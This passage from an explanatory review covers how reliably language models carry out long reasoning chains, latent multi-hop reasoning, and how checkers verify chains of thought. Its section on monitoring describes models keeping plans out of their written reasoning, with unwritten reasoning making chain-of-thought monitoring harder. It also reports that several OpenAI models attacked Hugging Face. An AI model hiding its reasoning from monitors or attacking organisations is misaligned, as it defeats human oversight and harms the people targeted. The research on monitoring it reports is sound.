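All four would look almost perfect on a test of single additions. Sinha and colleagues' main point is that when error rates are already low, a reduction that short tests can barely detect makes much longer tasks possible.

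Adding up a long list doesn't necessarily require a long sequence of steps, because one can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Sinha and colleagues therefore also had models multiply chains of 2-by-2 grids of numbers, which theorists believe is harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two grids without written reasoning, but models again got much further with it.

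### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also gave the models the words one at a time and asked for the new total after each. Without written reasoning, nearly all models got the first total right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The error rate also rose as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They scored turn 100 as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The largest models were almost perfect when the record contained no mistakes, but did worse the more mistakes it contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an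 error-filled text with more errors. Larger models were no less prone to it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely once a chain contains one, so it doesn't reduce the chance that a whole chain is right. Before the first mistake, the error rate per step rises only if length itself causes errors, as it did for the smaller models. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where a model could otherwise recover from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning.

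Telling models to recheck their totals didn't solve the problem. Some reached their text limit sooner, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better, but only because a model needs just the latest total to continue this task.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the same idea to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without training in long reasoning. Each request contained only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system requested each move at least three times and continued until one answer was three votes ahead. It finished the puzzle without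 an error.

The attempts rarely shared a mistake. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two separate runs never both failed on the same position. The system also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused. Discarding long replies hardly changed the average error rate, since they were rare, but it removed many of the cases in which two votes on the same move were both wrong. Even so, one position needed 18 rounds of voting.

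Sinha and colleagues tried voting on each running total, but it barely helped. Their model was often more likely to be wrong than right when it had to add two numbers per turn without reasoning, and voting can't correct a step where the most common answer is wrong.

In Meyerson and colleagues' run, every position depended on the one before it, so the run is a correct chain about a million steps deep. The chain was unusually easy because the prompt supplied the strategy, every step applied the same short rule, and the current position contained everything the next step needed. In a mathematical proof, a step may depend on a lemma from 40 pages earlier, and nobody has a list of the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is working out what to do, from execution, and they tested only execution. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can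 divide up this way.

Isolating the steps also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026), which uses one request per move as a baseline for Hanoi and another puzzle, notes that discarding the history prevents earlier errors from building up in the text. But a model that sees only the current position cannot notice that an earlier move was wrong, so it has to get each step right the first time.

### Tests of newer models

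Depth still matters for models released since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at least in practical work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) reported results for six models on computer tasks made up of consecutive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 47% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. At those rates, 47% of six-segment runs would succeed for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These figures agree with the compounding formula only because of how the researchers calculated the average, so they don't show that each segment is equally risky. The failures also seem to cluster, since all six models failed the same 29 of the 90 tasks they all attempted.

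*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (June 2026) tests whether the error rate stays constant. In two of its three kinds of problem, the best models' accuracy fell as a constant error rate would predict, up to 50 steps. These models got between 92% and 99% of steps right, which over 50 steps means getting between 2% and 61% of problems right. In the third kind, which asked about chains of social relationships, every model's accuracy collapsed beyond five steps, and the best model's had fallen to 50% before five. A model's error rate on one kind of chain is therefore a poor guide to how many steps it can handle on another.

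### Harth's four steps

Early in 2025, Harth argued in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* that language models could manage only about four steps that each depend on the last. Harth believes that people have one mental process that generates thoughts and another that assesses them, and that language models have only the first. The models can imitate the second by writing out their reasoning and checking it, but a long argument gives them many chances to go wrong.

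The main example is a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four adjacent cards must each have two neighbours whose numbers match each other, and the other three must not. One solution is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed. A few months later it wrote out some reasoning but usually still got the puzzle wrong, and by early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 could solve it. Harth admitted making up the figure of four steps, and expected models to gain perhaps one reliable step every so many months. A commenter replied that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every four to six months. Another saw no great difference between reasoning for three steps and for a thousand. Harth acknowledged that sequential reasoning might turn out to be a single trick, in which case models could go from 4 steps to 1,000 in two years.

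GPT-5 passed 2,000 steps within the year on tasks with a fixed procedure. Harth could fairly answer that such tests, like the million-move run, give the model the plan, and that dividing up a problem is usually the hardest part. But models have since divided up problems themselves. Within two years of Harth writing that they clearly couldn't yet do long research on their own, they had proved VP ≠ VNP, which had been open for decades. The estimate of slow, step-by-step progress was wrong, at least for mathematics. The estimate of four or five steps is still about right only for unusual cases, such as the chains of social relationships.

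Harth also claimed that models do worse when nobody can easily verify whether a step is correct, and worse still when they have to invent a new concept. In chess, for example, it is easy to verify that a move allows checkmate but much harder to verify that a quiet defensive move is wise. This claim has held up better, though there is less evidence about it, partly because researchers can't easily score such steps. *The Tasteful Agent* (September 2026) tested models on decisions in long projects where later work shows which option was better. Models were less accurate when that later work was further in the future. Raising reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Both models wrote the most reasoning about the decisions they most often got wrong, so they seem to have detected which ones were hard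 without being able to work out the answer.

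## Studies of models' internal steps and of how far the written chain reflects them

A written chain of thought may not match the calculation that produced the model's answer. The model can leave out a step, or write one that has no effect on the answer. The written argument can still be sound. Mathematicians often publish a proof that differs from the way they found the result, and readers can still check it line by line. But a checker has to reconstruct any step the model left out, and if the written steps didn't produce the answer, checking them reveals little about how the model will handle the next question. On ProLong, for instance, GPT-5.5 often answered "unprovable" correctly but named the wrong fact as missing.

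### Looking for an unwritten step

Researchers call "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" a two-hop question because answering it takes two inferences: that Dallas is in Texas, and that the capital of Texas is Austin. If a model writes "Texas" before "Austin", a reader can check both inferences. If it answers "Austin" immediately, it may have worked out the state internally, or it may only have learned that Dallas and Austin often appear together.

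To tell these apart, researchers look for a representation of Texas inside the network. One method copies the list of numbers the model computed for a token at some layer into a separate run, whose prompt asks the model to describe it. If the model then writes "Texas", the list contained that information, but the model may not have used it in the original run. A stronger test replaces the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California. If the answer changes to Sacramento, the model was using the state to find the capital.

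An attribution graph maps such influences. Its nodes are the input tokens, internal patterns called features, and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how strongly each node affects others. In the Dallas example, a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin would be evidence of two inferences, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin would be evidence of a shortcut, though a model can use both at once.

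The internal steps don't always appear in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used the copying method on questions that the models had answered correctly. In Meta's Llama 3, the answer to a three-hop question became readable at the question's last token around layer 5 on average, but the first intermediate answer only around layer 18. If the model had worked out each answer from the previous one at that token, the intermediate answer would have appeared first. The model may have done the early steps at other tokens, or guessed the answer from associations and confirmed it later. Finding every intermediate answer inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the model reasoned from one to the next.

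Tools for reading these intermediate answers are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new "lens", a formula that translates a layer's activity into the words it is likely to lead to. It discards sources of noise that affected an earlier version, and it revealed the intermediate results in a model's reasoning more reliably than that version did. They ask readers to treat this finding as preliminary.

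### Combining two facts without writing

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to rule out remembered answers. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 such pairs of facts, with the two facts in each pair kept in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They tested the models on the same kind of question about the other 243 pairs.

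The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the spouse's name, but all four did no better than chance when they didn't write it.

The order in which the layers store the facts could cause this. A model has to find the spouse before it can look up the spouse's birthplace. If it stores the marriage in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the calculation has already passed layer 10 by the time it needs the birthplace. But if models stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so layer order can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to store the marriages in its first 12 layers and the birthplaces in the next 12, and it still couldn't combine them.

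The same study found that models could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the person who created Kevin's favourite language. So models can make inferences without writing out the steps, but they do not always do so when they know both premises.

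How well models combine facts also depends on the type of intermediate answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?"

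*Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch and tested them on a two-hop question, which asked for a birth year that the model could find only through an intermediate person. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% accuracy. Adding 500 tokens of background text reduced their accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

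### How many hops recent models manage

Commercial models are much larger and can now make two or three inferences about real facts without writing them out. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" A model that always gave the most common answer would score under 5%.

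| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best result | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, contains no intermediate results. It can't make the calculation deeper, but it gives the model more places to calculate in parallel. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini's scores are slightly less certain because Google doesn't let users switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt marked any answer with visible reasoning wrong, but some reasoning may have gone unreported.

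Much of the difficulty is recalling the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work through longer chains from memory. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, asking each question at least 20 times. Four of the questions ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the four questions differ only in how they identify the capital.

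| How the question identifies the capital | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Also having to recall Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact, cut Astra's accuracy by two thirds. This suggests that the number of hops matters, not only how obscure the facts are. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three. These figures are rough because asking one question 50 times measures how consistently a model answers it, not how well it would do on 50 different questions. Subramani also describes the study as unsystematic.

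### Why unwritten reasoning is increasing

Part of the reason may be Astra's design. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that part of the model's network is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. This lets the model do more calculation before it writes a token. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

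Subramani thinks looping may help a lot even if it less than doubles the depth, because it gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers. In the example of Russ and Hay, a model that found the spouse in layer 20 could go back to layer 10 for the birthplace. Nobody outside OpenAI has tested this by comparing Astra with a version that has no loops.

Better training also seems to help models solve problems without written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models better at predicting text are also better at this, and that some design changes help too. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

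Researchers can also measure how much a model can reason without writing by how long the questions it answers take people. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested 14 models on 43 sets of questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects, without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and the equivalent time for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the human times are estimates made by a model.

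Subramani mentions early indications of a time horizon of about 30 minutes for Astra. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken more than three years. Yet Astra often fails multi-hop questions that someone who knows the facts could answer in under two minutes. This can happen because a 30-minute mathematics problem may consist largely of calculations that a network can do in parallel, whereas each hop needs the result of the one before. A model's time horizon therefore doesn't measure how many inferences it can make in a row without writing them down.

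The number of hops a model makes per written step matters to a checker because each step may hide several inferences. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that makes two hops per step could reason twice as deep in a chain of the same length. The reader would then have to fill in every other inference.

### Whether readers can tell which sentences mattered

A model that can answer a question immediately may still write a page of reasoning when asked. That reasoning could be a rationalisation, an argument built to fit an answer the model had already reached. Even when the written reasoning contributes to the answer, a reader may misjudge which parts mattered.

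Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify which earlier sentence in a chain of thought caused a later one. They recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees online. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote a chain of thought for 15 easy school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed substantially, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the later one. Each participant answered 50 questions, picking the one real cause from four earlier sentences, and could see how the later sentence would begin if the cause were missing.

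Participants picked correctly 29% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific education nor familiarity with AI reasoning made a significant difference. People who took longer over a question did no better on it. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 questions, but that answer was right on only 10 of them. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's chains and 21%, worse than guessing, for Qwen's.

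In one of the test's questions, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restates this in its chain, then writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and, later, "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct answer for what caused the later sentence is the "Hmm" sentence, because without it the model would have started planning what to find instead. The restatement of the sprint's length doesn't count as a cause, because the model can also copy the figure from the problem itself.

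The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting how deleting a sentence will change a model's text, but not that they can't follow the argument. A premise is a sentence that makes a step valid, while a cause, in this experiment, is a sentence that prompts the model to write that step. These can be different sentences. A reader needs the premise to check the arithmetic and the cause to learn why the model chose that approach, but reading the text is a poor way to find the cause. The problems were also easy enough that the models may not have needed most of the text. Causes could be easier to identify in a chain where each result depends on the previous one.

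### Checking a step from the inside

If the written chain is an incomplete record of the model's calculation, a checker could examine the calculation directly. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They first replaced some parts of each layer with transcoders. A transcoder is trained to imitate the part it replaces while keeping only a few features active at a time, which makes its activity easier to interpret.

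For each written step, the researchers traced influences backwards from the output to build an attribution graph, and kept the nodes and arrows that accounted for most of the influence. They then summarised the graph in a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, in which layers, and how densely the arrows connected them. Using labelled examples, they trained a classifier to identify wrong steps from these numbers, without using the step's wording.

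The table gives the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how many right steps the classifier flags when set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method tested | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 76% | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 76% | 59% | 79% |
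| School word problems | 70% | 63% | 80% |

The other methods used the model's confidence in its words or simpler measures of its internal activity. The graph adds information about errors, but these false alarm rates are far too high for long chains. If false alarms are independent, a chain of ten correct arithmetic steps would avoid any false alarm only 1% of the time. In the logic task, where only 0.2% of steps were wrong, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 wrong steps in every 10,000 but also flag about 7,900 correct ones. A less sensitive setting would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

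Zhao and colleagues also trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others. They describe the signs of error as highly specific to each type of task, so a classifier that works on arithmetic may not detect a mistake in a word problem. This limits its use on long arguments, which often mix several kinds of reasoning. They corrected some wrong steps by changing the activity of individual features, which is evidence that those features helped cause the errors.

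The method requires full access to the model, and its inventors consider it too resource-intensive for routine checking. It may also miss errors carried forward from earlier steps. If a model correctly adds 7 to a total that was already wrong, the network may work correctly during that addition.

### Monitoring a chain and verifying it

A monitor looks for signs of something specific in a chain, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This can be much easier than verifying the chain, because one revealing sentence is enough. According to a policy expert whom Kahn interviewed, reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct how several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators didn't need to check every inference in those chains.

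Longer chains are therefore easier to monitor but harder to verify. Suppose each paragraph independently has a 2% chance of revealing a plan and contains one step with a 1% chance of being wrong. A chain of 10 paragraphs then has an 18% chance of revealing the plan and a 90% chance of having every step right. For a chain of 100 paragraphs, the chances are 87% and 37%.

This advantage disappears if the model keeps the plan out of its text. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Because of this and the growth of unwritten reasoning, they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text. Longer chains also give a monitor more chances to raise false alarms.

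Anthropic's interpretability team now works partly on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors had become more urgent, because reading a model's text may catch fewer problems as more of its reasoning goes unwritten. A monitor might show that a model is considering deception even if the model never writes about it. A checker would still need to examine a long proof to find an invalid step in it.

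## Experiments on language models checking long reasoning

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had models look for mistakes in long texts, rather than solve problems as in the tests of deduction. Their dataset, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 chains of thought that three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote about problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average chain has about 4,400 tokens, or six to seven printed pages. GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors.

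The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8%. It caught 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. Reasoning models had no advantage. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 27%, while GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored 38%. The best process reward model scored 29%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show what models can do now.

Models that read the whole chain at once did much better on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens than on chains of 4,000 to 7,000. Process reward models, which score one section after another, had scores that changed less with length but were lower overall. Some of the decline may come from F1 itself, which falls when a smaller share of sections is wrong, even if the checker is just as accurate. A checker that catches 60% of wrong sections and flags 10% of right ones has an F1 of 60% if one section in 5 is wrong,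 but only 27% if one in 30 is, because most of its flags are then false alarms. This would also lower the scores of process reward models, though, and theirs changed less with length, so the models that read the whole chain probably did get worse at finding errors in longer chains.

The process reward models were more useful for deciding where to look first. The section of a chain that the best model scored lowest was wrong 49% of the time.

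### Newer checkers and harder mathematics

*ProcessBench* (2024) uses shorter solutions and a simpler task, in which the checker names the earliest wrong step of a mathematical solution or says there is none. The best process reward model reached an F1 of 78%, calculated over whole solutions as in *SCAN*.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on harder material in *Hard2Verify*, and it scored 37%. They collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which have no short final answer to compare. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and found 42% wrong.

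When checkers had to judge every step, the weaker ones passed nearly all of them. The table shows rates derived from the published averages. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps passed and the share of wrong steps caught. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which used a different prompt.

| Checker | Wrong steps missed | Right steps flagged | Balanced F1 |
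|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | 10% | 74% |

GPT-5 scored 86% on judging steps. Wang and colleagues later got 85% from GPT-5.4 with the same prompt, so the newer version was no better. Finding the first error was harder, and GPT-5 scored only 70% on it.

Combining copies of one model was useful because they did not all miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues had three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b each list the defects in a solution. The copies then debated the lists, or another model call merged them. Each copy alone scored below Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but together the copies beat all three by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. In general, combining checkers helped mainly by reducing missed errors.

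A checker's explanations can also help the reasoner. Another model retried 877 competition answers that such a jury had marked as faulty. It got 71% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76% when also told what was wrong with those steps.

### Why the first error is hard to find in a long chain

In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test built from records of AI agents using tools, checkers were less accurate on the longest quarter of the records. Their accuracy at judging individual steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22.

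A checker can correctly name the first error only if it raises no false alarm before reaching it. Suppose it flags 2% of right steps and catches 80% of wrong ones. It will correctly name a first error at step 5 about 74% of the time, but one at step 40 only 36% of the time, even though it judges every step equally well. This explains why accuracy at finding the first error falls faster than accuracy on individual steps. Accuracy on individual steps also falls because the checkers seem to have judged steps less well in longer records, though a version of Gemini that reasoned before answering stayed fairly stable. The version without reasoning got much worse.

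### Hiding rejected claims from the checker

An early error can mislead a checker in the same way that it misleads the reasoner. You and colleagues designed a method, ARES, that prevents this by judging each claim using only the claims accepted so far:

1. Start a list of accepted claims that contains only the base claims.
2. Ask a language model how likely it is that the next derived claim follows from the list.
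3. Add the claim to the list with that probability, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole procedure many times. A claim's score is its average probability over all the runs, and the checker flags claims whose score is below some threshold.

For example, the claim that Sarah is going for an evening run has a probability of 85%, so it is on the list in about 85% of trials. A later claim that she will come home tired is judged with the first claim on the list in those trials and without it in the rest.

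The following table shows the scores for the example in which a chain uses a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG. Claims 5 and 6 are right, claim 7 contains the mistake, and claim 8 is a propagated error.

| Claim | ARES | Judged from all earlier claims | Judged from base claims only | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. VD gives H3 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6. H3 gives AZ | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
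| 7. AZ gives SG (no such rule) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8. SG gives C6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

ARES never adds claim 7 to the list, so when it reaches claim 8, SG is missing and it can't apply the rule about SG. Of the seven other methods that You and colleagues tested, four accepted claim 8. The other three rejected it, but they also rejected the correct claim 5. One of these three used only the base claims. The base claims do establish H3, but this takes five steps, and the underlying model didn't detect it. ARES has the model check one step at a time, which is easier, but it can't make up for a model that is bad at single steps.

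The number of runs needed for m derived claims is

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many runs, the probability that any score is more than ε away from the value that infinitely many runs would give is at most δ. If δ and ε are both 0.1, a chain of 10 claims needs 265 runs and a chain of 1,000 needs only 496. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the model is confidently wrong about a step, more runs will just estimate the same wrong score more precisely.

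Scores also tend to fall along a sound chain. If the model is 99% sure of every step and rejects any claim whose premise is missing, the hundredth claim gets a score of about 37% (0.99^100). In a long enough chain, a fixed threshold would reject every claim past some point, unless the model is almost certain of each step.

On synthetic chains like the one in the table, this didn't happen within 50 steps. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 89%, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40% on the longest chains. Those scores are hardly better than the 33% or so that a checker would get by giving every claim the same verdict, since about half of the claims in this test are wrong.

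The advantage was much smaller on reasoning that hadn't been built to contain propagated errors. On DeltaBench, ARES scored 71%, judging each claim from all earlier claims scored 70%, and judging the whole chain at once scored 38%. Nearly all of the improvement came from judging claims one at a time rather than from hiding the rejected ones. These figures aren't comparable with the 40.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, because the two studies calculate macro-F1 differently. On PRMBench, a collection of mathematical solutions, ARES and the whole-chain judge tied at 64%. You and colleagues explain that natural chains contain fewer propagated errors and that annotators don't always mark them. The whole-chain judge also sometimes returned the wrong number of scores, so some of its trouble with long chains may have come from miscounting.

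Discarding rejected claims can remove sound ones when the checker makes a mistake. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that marks claims as propagated errors if they depend on a faulty one. In its worst cases, the tool wrongly flagged an early statement and then a long run of later statements that depended on it. A person reviewing the flags can clear the whole run by correcting the first verdict, but an automatic system would discard most of a sound argument.

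### Dividing a solution into pieces

In *NCV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke the solutions in ProcessBench into small assertions and had a model judge them in order, with three votes on each. They compared this with having the same model read the whole solution eight times and taking the majority verdict.

| Checker and problems | Flawless solutions passed, whole | In pieces | Errors located, whole | In pieces |
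|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, school | 98% | 95% | 49% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, olympiad | 96% | 69% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, school | 97% | 92% | 73% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, olympiad | 94% | 54% | 31% | 49% |

On olympiad problems, both models located many more errors when they checked solutions in pieces, but they also rejected far more flawless solutions. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pieces, as in the checker formula. If a checker wrongly flags 3.6% of correct pieces, only 69% of flawless ten-piece solutions pass. On school problems, dividing the solutions made Llama worse at both locating errors and accepting flawless solutions. Averaged over all four sets of problems, Llama scored 58% whether or not the solutions were divided.

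Zhang and colleagues emphasise how little computation their method needs, but the figures for Qwen2.5-32B seem to come from a version that needs much more, because it writes out reasoning about each piece. These figures average 69%, which matches that version's score in a separate comparison. The version that needs less computation answers only yes or no. It scored 61% in the same comparison, still well above the 49% for reading the whole solution.

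In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as modules in ordinary mathematical English before checking it. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and names the other modules it uses. The model checks each module separately and assumes that the modules named in it are correct. Another model call then collects the objections and drops minor ones, such as typos, depending on how strict the user wants to be. The system repeats all this several times and accepts a proof only if every run accepts it.

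In one olympiad solution, an early result is that a set of numbers can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. In the original text, the two statements are far enough apart that a reader could miss the change. The rewrite put the exact wording of the early result next to the argument that uses it, and the checker caught the error.

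Barkallah and colleagues rewrote proofs from Hard2Verify as modules, which didn't get longer as the proofs did. They also proved that if a proof divides into short modules with few connections, a transformer of fixed size can check it in separate calls, and a longer proof needs more calls but not longer ones. The theorem assumes that the rewrite is faithful, but a model can introduce or repair errors while rewriting.

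On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini caught about 90% of wrong steps in eight runs, with or without the rewrite. With the rewrite, it wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Rewriting the proof and then checking it all at once also worked better than checking the original, so some of the benefit comes from making the premises explicit. Checking the original steps one by one, with or without the rest of the solution in view, worked less well than the full method.

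### Checking research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later acknowledged. Even after eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors. It also flagged several other places per paper, though some of those may be real errors that nobody has acknowledged. Unlike on Hard2Verify, the rewrite helped the model find more errors. This could be because dividing a proof matters more as it gets longer, or because the papers were harder than the competition solutions.

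A more precise test used proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians gave AI systems problems from their own research and refereed the results. Of the 16 proofs in the test, 13 were flawed, and the referees had described 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the rewrite and 54% without it. In both cases, about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's. Further runs raised the share of errors found with the rewrite to 71% but barely changed the share found without it.

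Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a system on 21 proofs from the same project, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The system divides a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in full. It must list which statements come from the proof, which come from the literature and which are routine. It can mark a step as flawed only after showing a specific error and confirming it on a second look. If it can neither complete a step nor show that the step is wrong, it leaves the step open and doesn't accept the proof. The table shows averages over three trials.

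| Method | Flawed proofs missed (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Sun's system | 0 | 3 |

Sun's system caught all ten flawed proofs, but it gave 18 correct verdicts in total, the same number as plain sentence-by-sentence reading. Catching all ten is weak evidence that the system rarely misses flawed proofs, because a checker that misses a quarter of them would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

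The three valid proofs that the system rejected relied on unstated conventions. Two of them divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which experts in that field assume are nonzero, although the stated conditions allow zeros. A referee might have asked for a sentence of explanation, so whether these rejections were false alarms depends partly on how much a proof is expected to spell out.

Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply told to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had learned from public discussions of these proofs, but if it hadn't, the simplest method worked best.

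### Smaller checkers and stricter instructions

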